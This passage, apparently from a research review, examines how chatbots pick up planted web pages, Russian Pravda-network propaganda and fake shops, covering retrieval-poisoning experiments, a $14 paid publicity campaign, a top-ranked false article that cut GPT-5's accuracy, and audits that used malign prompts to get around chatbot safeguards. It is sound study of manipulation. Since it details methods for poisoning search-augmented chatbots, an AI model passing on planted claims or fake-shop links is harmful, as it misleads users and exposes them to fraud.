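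All of these rates also assume that somebody asks about the invented topic. The researchers wrote their questions for a user who had already heard the claim or the term, perhaps in a forum or from a friend. In their example, a parent asks about a made-up supplement by name and wants to know whether it is safe. The study did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where the chatbot would find far more pages on the subject.

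### Ten chatbots and three topics

Liu and colleagues tested fewer topics but more chatbots, including several that few people outside China use. Their first experiment covered an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard and a real question of opinion, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. In April 2026 they published nine pages on each topic. They then asked all ten chatbots five questions per topic every day for a week.

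Across the 1,004 answers, the cite rate was 17.5% and the marker appearance rate was 7.5%. Both rates varied widely between topics. For each topic, the table counts only answers from the day a chatbot first linked to one of the pages on that topic.

| Topic | Chatbots that linked to a page | Answers with a link | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (62.9%) | 66 of 205 (32.2%) |
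| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (18.8%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36.5%) | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |
| All three | | 176 of 375 (46.9%) | 73 of 375 (19.5%) |

The 17.5% is the same 176 answers with a link, divided by all 1,004 answers instead of the 375 in the table. Two of the 629 answers left out of the table contained a marker without a link, so the full week has 75 answers with markers and the table has 73.

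The smaller denominator can make a chatbot look far more susceptible than it was. Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, has a cite rate of 100% for the invented concept. That rate covers only five answers, because Yuanbao first linked to a planted page on the last day of the week. Those five answers are 14% of the 35 that the team planned to collect from it on that topic. Using the planned number of answers also lowers ChatGPT's rate, from 35% to 20%.

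After the first link, the cite rate for the invented concept was a little over three times the rate for the opinion question. The team planned 350 answers on each topic over the whole week, which would put the two rates at about 37% and 5%, a ratio of eight to one. The figures from after the first link greatly understate the gap because they leave out the seven chatbots that never linked to a page about junior programmers.

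Existing coverage doesn't seem to explain the difference between topics by itself. People had already written a great deal about AI and programmers, but the keyboard was as fictional as the engineering concept, and only three chatbots linked to its pages. Some of the keyboard questions asked for comparisons or buying advice, so real products may have competed with it. The researchers don't attribute the difference to any one factor, noting that novelty, competition and the purpose of the question all changed together.

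### Ten more invented topics

The team then repeated the test with ten everyday inventions, including a toy, a bookstore, a theme park and a late-night soymilk stall. Each topic had three pages. The researchers asked every chatbot three questions about each topic daily for a week, which gave 210 answers per topic and 2,100 in all. Of these, 680 (32.4%) linked to a planted page and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker.

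Nine of the ten topics produced a link or a marker. A single hit in 210 answers was enough to count a topic as a success, but each of the nine had between 47 and 122 answers with a link. The tenth, a scented storage box, had none. When the researchers looked at the answers, the chatbots seemed to have misread the product's name or changed it to something else before searching.

The team got these higher rates in favorable conditions. It used the publishing sites that had worked best in the first experiment and chose new topics with little competition. The higher rates therefore don't mean that the first experiment was unlucky.

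Links also came with content more often for the new topics. In the first experiment, fewer than half as many answers had markers as had links, while here the two numbers were almost equal. This may be because there is little to say about an imaginary soymilk stall except its price and opening hours, both of which came from the planted pages.

DeepSeek did not link to a planted page on any of the ten topics, or on the three in the first experiment. That is a better record than any other chatbot's, but 13 topics are a small sample. If we treat each topic as one trial, the Wilson interval allows for DeepSeek linking to planted pages on up to 23% of topics. The result also doesn't show why the pages were missing. DeepSeek may have treated them as unreliable, or its search may not have returned them.

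In another experiment, the team invented six pieces of equipment and published a different number of pages about each: 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The chatbots' answers contained 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 links to those pages, respectively. Six unrelated numbers have only a 1 in 720 chance of falling in rising order, so luck is a poor explanation. But the test counted links, so an answer that linked to five pages counted five times. With more pages online, the total could rise even if no additional answers linked to any of them. The team also used a different topic for each number of pages and published the topics at different times. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much a second or a twentieth page adds.

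### Links to deleted pages

The deletion test described earlier used the 27 pages from the first experiment. Before the deletion, the chatbots picked up the pages at very different speeds. Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, linked to pages about the invented concept on the first day, while links from ChatGPT and Wenxin, from the Chinese company Baidu, increased more gradually from the third day to the fifth. Alibaba's Qwen never linked to pages about that concept, but it linked to pages on both other topics on the first day.

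Links to the opinion pages disappeared within a day of the deletion. Doubao linked to the pages about the invented concept on all four remaining days, and several other chatbots did so occasionally. Qwen had been the main source of links to the keyboard pages, but after the deletion those links came from Yuanbao and Doubao.

Stored copies probably explain some of this. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a copy of a page they fetched for another user. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. A page that had failed to load could also stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it.

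A copy that lasts a day would more easily explain the first links after the deletion than those on the fourth day. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* also didn't cover Doubao, so its storage times may not apply there. A search engine may also have been slow to update its index, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. Whatever the cause, a user who clicked such a link would have found no page to check.

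### One purchase

Paid services already offer to do what the researchers did by hand. Liu and colleagues followed one such service from payment to chatbot answer. They invented a medical-imaging technique, checked that chatbots and search engines had no information about it, and then paid a provider $14 to publicize it.

The provider published 13 posts within 28 minutes of the payment. An hour after that, Doubao linked to one of them and repeated several of the invented terms. Because the terms had been absent before the purchase, the posts were almost certainly the source.

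The purchase shows that a cheap commercial service can get an invented claim into one chatbot's answer. However, it was a single order on a topic with no competition, and the paper gives no success rate. The purchase also doesn't show that the provider had any special skill. Doubao had linked to the team's own unpaid pages within a day, so anyone who published posts about the technique might have had the same result. The researchers also surveyed the advertising of 13 companies in this business but didn't test whether the advertised services work.

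### Does an appearance mean that the chatbot believed the page?

Both teams counted appearances of planted content, which can include critical mentions. For answers without a link, Guerra and colleagues told the judging model to count a marker even if the answer expressed doubt. Suppose a chatbot replies that one website reports a fashion for red aircraft, but that no other source confirms it. The study counts this answer as a success for the planted page, although a careful reader would doubt the claim. About a quarter of the answers that cited or used a page included a warning of this kind.

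A link may also be weak evidence of what the answer contains. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, Perplexity linked to the invented engineering concept's pages in 13 answers but repeated none of the markers. Qwen linked to the keyboard pages in 20 answers, and only one of those answers contained a marker. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* compared 602 questions across three services and found a similar gap for ordinary web pages, where the number of pages a service cites is a poor guide to how much each page contributes to the answer.

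### Null results on page optimization

Companies that sell GEO often advise clients to rewrite or restructure their pages for chatbots. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of rewriting on more than 1,900 questions in *C-SEO Bench*. They gave a model a question with a set of documents, rewrote one of the documents and checked whether the model now cited it earlier in its answer.

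With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area showed a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendation rather than question answering. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain.

The order in which the model received the documents mattered much more than rewriting them. For retail products, placing a document first moved its citation up by an average of 2.77 places, while the best rewriting method moved it up by 0.36. That method left 61% of the products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. Its benefit also shrank as more sellers adopted it, since one product can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

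These results look very different from those of the 2024 paper that introduced GEO, which reported that rewriting a page makes it more visible. Puerto and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the papers measuring different outcomes. The earlier paper mainly measured how many words of the answer dealt with a page. A chatbot can write more about a page without citing it any sooner, so both sets of measurements can be right.

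*C-SEO Bench* tested two small models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers supplied the documents, so the test can't show whether rewriting a page helps a search engine find it. They also studied only honest improvements to a page, not hidden instructions or other attacks.

Chen and Koudas studied five practices that GEO advisers commonly recommend, using live services where search is part of the process. When they compared pages from different websites, each practice was associated with 7.5% to 21% more links. When they compared pages within the same website, none of the five had a significant effect. The practices are more common on websites that chatbots already cite often, so comparing pages across websites mixes the effect of a practice with the advantages of the website. Pages whose text more closely matched the questions people asked did get more links even within the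 same website, but that match is a matter of relevance more than styling.

This was an observational study, so pages on the same website could still differ in ways that the researchers didn't measure. But its result points in the same direction as the small and uncertain styling effect in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues' study provides no evidence about styling, because all of its pages followed the same template. Styling may still have a modest benefit, but the larger differences in these studies come from whether the search finds a page and how high the page ranks.

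### Would the same thing happen on a well-covered topic?

Both October studies mostly used topics with little web coverage, so their pages faced almost none of the competition that a false claim about vaccines, for example, would face. The 42% success rate for invented subjects therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for well-known ones.

The studies give only hints about topics with extensive coverage. Liu and colleagues' opinion question, the only such topic in their first experiment, had the weakest results, but 16 answers still linked to a planted page. Guerra and colleagues attached one absurd claim, about acrylic nails, to the heavily reported Epstein case. The claim appeared in one of nine answers, which is low for a claim tied to a news event, but a single topic is weak evidence because results varied so much between topics.

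Coverage could protect a topic in two ways. Good pages may push the planted one so far down the search results that the model never reads it. Or the model may read the planted page along with the good ones and detect that it contradicts them. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested the second kind of protection on its own.

The researchers built four artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles, all about invented people, organizations and events. Several independent articles supported the true answer to each question. The models could search and read without limit, and each attempted 587 questions ten times in two conditions. In one condition they received ordinary search results, and in the other the researchers placed a single false article at the top of the first search's results.

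GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o1 and GPT-4o, showed similar drops. The models rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. A false page ranked first misled them even when correct evidence was plentiful.

However, the researchers put the page at the top of the results themselves, which would be the hard part on a real subject with thousands of good pages. The models also had never encountered these subjects in training, whereas a model that knows a good deal about vaccines has some basis for rejecting a false page about them. And the researchers deliberately made 43% of the artificial websites unreliable, so the models were not working with the best sources the real web can offer.

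A direct comparison would need planted pages on both obscure and well-covered subjects, which Guerra and colleagues explain is difficult. The success of planted pages already varies so much between obscure topics that a difference between, for example, an invented supplement and a real vaccine could come from the topics themselves rather than the amount of coverage. Researchers would have to keep the topic as constant as possible while changing how much reliable material exists about it. They would also have to publish false claims on subjects where people might act on them.

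## Do chatbots repeat propaganda and scams planted by others?

Researchers can study harmful false claims without publishing any, because propagandists and fraudsters have already put many online. In an *audit*, a tester asks public chatbots a fixed set of questions and categorizes the answers. This method lets researchers study war propaganda and fake shops, where planting a page would be hard to justify.

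An audit can measure how often chatbots pass on a false claim, but it can rarely identify the page that the claim came from. An auditor usually has no chatbot answers from before the false claim appeared, no control topic and no marker unique to one page. Hundreds of websites may carry the same claim, and the auditor's question often contains it.

### The Pravda network

Most of these audits concern Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine, and much of the debate is about a group of websites known as the Pravda network. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, described the group in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It is separate from the older website Pravda.ru. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by a disinformation research lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT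 company in Crimea. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate it automatically and republish it for dozens of countries and languages. They do no original reporting.

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted the articles that ten of its 97 sites published in 48 hours and extrapolated the average to the whole network. The output is clearly enormous, but the 3.6 million figure is only a rough estimate because it depends heavily on which sites were sampled. One Serbian-language site accounted for 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and leaving it out would have cut the average almost in half. Adding the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles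 in 48 hours, would have more than doubled the average.

The American Sunlight Project considered three motives the network's operators might have for publishing so much, and noted that these can go together. The operators may want language models to absorb their material (the grooming hypothesis). They may want to saturate the web with it so that people and other publishers come across it. Or they may want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable. The researchers thought the most likely intended audience was software, such as the programs that collect pages for search engines and training data.

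Their evidence is circumstantial. The sites have no search function, and their pages often scroll badly. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and at least half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. This could mean that the operation doesn't care about human readers, or that it is a low-budget one that failed to attract them. The report also treats the network's creation in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, as a sign of its purpose. However, one of the report's own footnotes dates the founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

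John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a roundtable in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." But Dougan is known for fake news sites outside the Pravda network, so his remark is weak evidence of what the network's operators intend. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the network almost certainly aims to influence language models, and reports that its articles are in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. Even if the paper is right about the aim, we still need to know whether the effort works.

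### How often do chatbots repeat the network's claims?

According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. The analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. One was that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social media platform, Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine.

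The analysts wrote three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, and the "leading" prompt assumes that it is true and asks for details. The "malign" prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. With ten chatbots, this gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 151 answers (33.55%), gave a non-response in 82 (18.22%) and debunked the claim in 217 (48.22%).

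Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to an article from the Pravda network, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim had no such link. In those cases, the chatbot may have found the claim on another website, learned it in training or accepted it from the prompt. NewsGuard notes that the network republishes other people's falsehoods, so chatbots could still pick them up from the original sources even if developers blocked every Pravda site. NewsGuard also wrote that Western AI systems now incorporate 3.6 million of the network's articles in their outputs, but that number is an estimate of how many articles the network published in a year. The chatbots in the audit linked to 92 different articles.

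In some answers, though, the source is clear. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots a neutral question about whether fighters of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit, had burned an effigy of Trump. The story came from a staged video. Four of the chatbots confirmed it and cited articles from the Pravda network, and one of the four gave the article's date. Of the eight chatbots that show sources, seven linked to the network at least once. So the network's pages reach answers through search, even when no one is trying to trick the chatbot.

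Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. They adapted five prompts from NewsGuard's report. Three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and the other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

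Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and Gemini gave about 14 of those. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all of them from Copilot rather than Gemini. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Of the other 30 answers with links, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest treated the Pravda articles as one side of conflicting reports, which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda website as a source of disinformation.

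### Would the same chatbot repeat the claim next time?

Alyukov and colleagues also measured how consistently each chatbot answered. They used the *Hamming loss*, which compares two sessions in which a tester asked the same questions:

Hamming loss = prompts on which the two sessions got different codes / all prompts

If one session of a chatbot supports a false claim on one of 13 prompts and another session supports none, the loss is 1/13, or about 8%. The researchers averaged the loss over pairs of sessions. For supporting false claims, the average was 3–4% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok and 17% for Gemini. For linking to Pravda sites, it was zero for ChatGPT and Gemini and 3–4% for Copilot and Grok.

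A low score can simply mean that the outcome is rare. A chatbot that never links to the network has a loss of zero, as does one that always links to it. Gemini's 17% also looks less reassuring given that it supported false claims 13.5% of the time. If it had supported claims at random at that rate, regardless of the question, two sessions would have disagreed on about 23% of prompts (2 × 0.135 × 0.865). The two published figures imply that when one Gemini session supported a claim, another session given the same prompt did so only about 37% of the time. Someone who asked Gemini once could easily have got the wrong idea of how it handles a particular claim.

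### Why 33% and 5% can both be correct

The two audits differ in almost every part of their design.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Ran on April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in three styles | 13, including 5 adapted from NewsGuard |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it with confidence, or with only a note of caution | Confirming it |
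| Answers that repeated the claim | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 of 450 (12%) | 34 of 416 (8%) |

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the two repetition rates. Their Wilson intervals are about 29–38% and 3–8%. These intervals are too narrow, because answers about the same claim tend to be alike, but the gap is very wide.

The chatbots in the two audits linked to the network's pages about equally often (last row), so the results differ mostly in how often the chatbots endorsed the claims. The comparison is rough because the audits tested different chatbots, and two of NewsGuard's ten never show sources.

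Prompt style probably explains a good part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and a chatbot that agrees to write a misleading article about an invented ban will repeat the false claim. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style. If the chatbots repeated false claims in response to 100 of the 150 malign prompts, the rate for the other 300 would be 51 in 300, or 17%, which is half NewsGuard's overall rate but still over three times the rate Alyukov and colleagues found.

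The results also depend on how answers are coded. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats a false claim as misinformation even if it adds "a caveat urging caution", so it groups hedged falsehoods with confident ones. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether the answer confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk.

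The stricter rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Alyukov and colleagues had counted all 30 of the other answers with Pravda links as repeating the claim, their rate would have risen from 5% to 12%, though counting hedged answers without such links could raise it further.

NewsGuard withheld the scores of individual chatbots, saying the problem was systemic, so outsiders can't check whether the four products in the later audit did better than the other six. If those four had repeated claims in 5% of their 180 answers, the other six would have had to repeat them in about 53% of theirs to produce NewsGuard's total. NewsGuard also didn't publish its full set of prompts, so nobody else can rerun the whole audit.

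Finally, the later audit came about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. News coverage of the report may have given chatbots better pages to find, and the companies may have fixed the examples it described. There is no direct evidence that either happened, but each would have lowered the April rate without making the March figure wrong.

Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see these claims. NewsGuard averaged its results over a deliberately difficult mix of prompts, and Alyukov and colleagues used a small set that included claims the press had already debunked. Either number means very little without a description of the questions.

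### Links to Russian state media

Russian propaganda can also reach chatbots through sources outside the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked for links to any source that researchers attribute to the Russian state, including official channels, state media such as RT and Sputnik, and sites tied to Russian intelligence. The European Union has sanctioned many of these sources.

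For each of five topics, such as peace talks and military recruitment in Ukraine, the investigators wrote a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. They translated the English questions into four other languages and put every version to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, collecting 300 answers. Almost 18% of the answers linked to a Russian state-attributed source. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited nearly three times as many of these sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while the type of question made little difference on Grok.

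This audit measures links, not false statements. A good answer about obstacles to peace could cite the Russian government to explain its position, and it would count toward the 18%. The malicious prompts also asked for sources, so their higher rate of links is partly due to the chatbots doing what the user requested. Gemini refused some of the biased and malicious questions, which keeps state media out of the answer but doesn't correct the user's assumption.

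The language of the question had little effect on how often chatbots linked to state-attributed sources. Spanish and Italian questions each produced such links in 12 of 60 answers, and French and German questions each did in 9 of 60. This doesn't rule out differences in tone, which academic researchers have found when they ask models about China in Chinese and in English.

Only two links in the audit went to the Pravda network. This may be because ISD asked about broad subjects that every large news outlet covers, while the earlier auditors started from claims that the network had published. ISD also didn't test Copilot, which produced nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found.

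Counting links to known sites also misses material that other sites have republished or cited. ChatGPT answered malicious questions in three languages with a link to an RT article on an Azerbaijani website. ISD found that around 900 websites, including major news outlets, had linked to Pravda articles within a year. In the sample it reviewed, just over 80% of the citations presented the article as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found citations of Pravda articles on Wikipedia too. A chatbot could repeat a claim from any of these pages without linking to the network, and an auditor who searched only for Pravda addresses would miss it.

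### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots link to the Pravda network because of data voids, subjects on which they find little else, rather than because grooming succeeded. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links should appear in response to all kinds of prompts. But 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from the prompts that followed obscure Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links to the network in 96 answers.

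The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues observed is evidence against the idea that the network has saturated the models so thoroughly that its sites turn up everywhere, although three prompts are a small basis for conclusions about well-covered topics. But a more modest grooming campaign, one that succeeded only in data voids, would produce the same pattern. In controlled tests by Guerra and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, pages that the researchers had planted themselves also did best on subjects with little coverage.

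A data void explains why a planted page has no competition, but not why the page is there. Without the Pravda article, the chatbot might have said that it could find nothing about the alleged laboratory. The false answer may therefore have required both the missing coverage and the planted article.

The researchers anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They say a campaign targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure stories. This is a fair argument about the operators' intentions but a weaker one about effects, because a network that republishes millions of articles will cover many obscure subjects even if its operators don't seek them out.

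Some of the dispute comes from different definitions of "grooming." Under NewsGuard's broad definition, the campaign succeeds when a chatbot finds a Pravda article while searching. Alyukov and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only training data. It's hard to tell from an audit of finished answers whether a claim came from search or from training data.

The researchers also considered whether the chatbots had made up the false answers. They thought this unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims, and independent inventions would rarely match. But the chatbots all received the same prompt, which was built around the false claim, so each could have agreed with it without having read any propaganda. This possibility is most serious for the answers that supported a claim without using a Pravda link, which made up at least 17 of the 21.

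The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If missing coverage is the main problem, the best remedy is more good material, and Alyukov and colleagues recommend support for journalism and warnings on searches that hit a data void. If the network is the main problem, developers should block its sites. NewsGuard, which sells a product for that purpose, warns that new domains keep appearing and that the same claims remain available elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues also worry about exaggerating the threat, because Russian campaigns overstate their own influence to justify their budgets. Developers can block known propaganda sites before the dispute is settled, since doing so is compatible with publishing better information.

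### Are chatbots worse than search engines?

People who don't ask a chatbot often use an ordinary search engine, which may return the same propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compares chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. For instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic monastery there, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

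In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then checked whether each answer began by giving the correct answer or challenging the false assumption, whether any part of it accurately examined the claim or its sources, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and the rest counted as "muddled."

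On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, well above the 48% in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. None fell for the question about the monastery. However, the newer questions included no malign prompts, and the claims and chatbots were different. Chatbots may well have improved, but these two figures can't show by how much. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, has audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

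To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A search failed if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. To keep the comparison fair, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate.

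The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Overall, they debunked most claims, but they left claims unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers.

The test was lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the claim, even if few people would click on it. A chatbot's answer passed if it contained a useful warning anywhere. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who went to France for medical treatment had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it mention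 that it could find no official confirmation. An answer like this would mislead a hurried reader, so the comparison applies only to people who read everything the search engine or chatbot shows them.

Google disputed the method, saying that many of the supposedly failed answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about rarity is correct, and Alyukov and colleagues make it too. An audit estimates how often a chatbot gets a certain kind of question wrong, and actual exposure is that rate multiplied by the number of people who ask. The companies have the records of what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to release aggregated figures.

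Google's defense of the failed answers is less convincing when an AI summary opens with a falsehood and the user has to follow a link to find the correction. Still, the objection shows that the results depend heavily on how answers are coded. NPR's "muddled" category keeps some information that a simple count of right and wrong answers would lose.

Companies can also change the results after an audit. NPR shared the questions Bing had failed with Microsoft, and Bing no longer produces a summary for them. Google said it had updated some of its answers. Asking the same 30 questions again would probably show an improvement, but it might not extend to claims that no journalist has reported to the company. A second audit would need new claims to test that.

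NPR also noticed that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have caused the failures, or there may have been few reliable pages about those claims (a data void), leaving Claude with more propaganda to cite and less to correct it with. In Wack's working paper, AI tools were more often inaccurate where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That fits the data-void explanation, but it also suggests that adding questionable pages could make answers worse.

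### Fake shops

Fraudsters have a more direct reason than propagandists to appear in a chatbot's answer, since one click can bring them a payment. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. The Verge reported the results. Risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

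Across the three services, 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop. Another 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned the user against it. Antipov (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers, about 9% of which contained a risky site. So roughly 5% of all answers recommended one. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

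Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses as "risky", so the label doesn't always mean fraudulent. An abandoned address may be harmless today, although a fraudster could take it over later. Podqi also counted mentions that came with a warning. An answer that debunks propaganda is mostly adequate even if it links to the claim, but a link to a fake shop is more dangerous because the user can follow it and hand over card details.

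Questions about international delivery and regional websites were much riskier than some others, with 16% of answers leading to risky sites. The chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Answers about well-known brands led to risky sites about half as often as answers about smaller ones. This resembles the pattern for propaganda, since chatbots can find little reliable material about a small brand in a country where it has no shop.

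A company can create a data void by closing down. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT about bags from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, and some of the links in the answer led to fraudulent copies of the retailer's site. Landymore reports that Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website, though customers were still likely to look for one. Ask Silver's examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

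As with the propaganda audits, we can't tell whether the fraudsters were aiming at chatbots. Copying a known brand helps a fake shop attract victims through ordinary search results as well as through chatbots. Podqi's figures include no comparison with search, so they don't show that asking a chatbot is riskier than searching on Google. Because Podqi wrote the questions itself, we can't tell from the study how many real shoppers saw these links or lost money. Podqi sells protection against this problem, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

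Google and OpenAI responded that they are still improving the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate. The answers may already have improved during the study. Podqi collected them in two rounds in September, and the share with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. With thousands of answers, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but changes in the chatbots, the search results or the fake shops could each explain it.

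## Did the model learn the claim in training or find it by searching?

The fix for a false claim depends on how it reached the answer. Blocking a website helps only if the chatbot found the claim there by searching. If the model learned the claim in training, the company has to correct or replace the model, or add something to the system prompt.

News reports sometimes state, without good evidence, how a claim reached a chatbot. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) treated NewsGuard's audit as evidence that Pravda articles had influenced chatbots by entering their training data, but an audit of finished answers can't establish that the influence came through training rather than search.

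### An invented eye condition

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two fake research papers. That April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit.

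Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a language model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she attributes the result mainly to training on Common Crawl, a web archive. The dates suggest that at least the first answers came from search instead. The first blog post went up in mid-March 2024 and the first fake paper on April 26, and chatbots were describing the condition within about six weeks of its invention. If those answers came from training, a company must have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it in that time. That process usually takes months, while a search engine can find a new page within days.

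The dates can't show whether the chatbots learned the claim in training or found it by searching, because the published accounts don't give the model versions, the number of attempts or whether each chatbot searched the web before it answered. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and a model might make up an answer about an unfamiliar condition. Others asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light. If a model answered one of these with the word "bixonimania", it almost certainly drew on the team's material, through training or search, because it wouldn't come up with that word by chance.

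Chatbots were still suggesting the condition in 2025, and those answers are harder to explain. Some models in use by then could have trained on the 2024 posts. Other researchers had also cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed journal, which gave the condition another way into both search results and training data. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would suggest bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities. A model could do this from memory or after a search, and she mentions live internet access as one way false information gets in.

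Nobody can rerun the original test because the companies have replaced the models, the journal has retracted the article that cited the fake paper, and the web is now full of pages about the hoax. A chatbot that correctly describes bixonimania as made up today could have learned this in training or found it by searching.

### Comparing the page's date with the training cutoff

A page that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff can't have influenced its answer through training, but an older page could have done so through training, search, or both.

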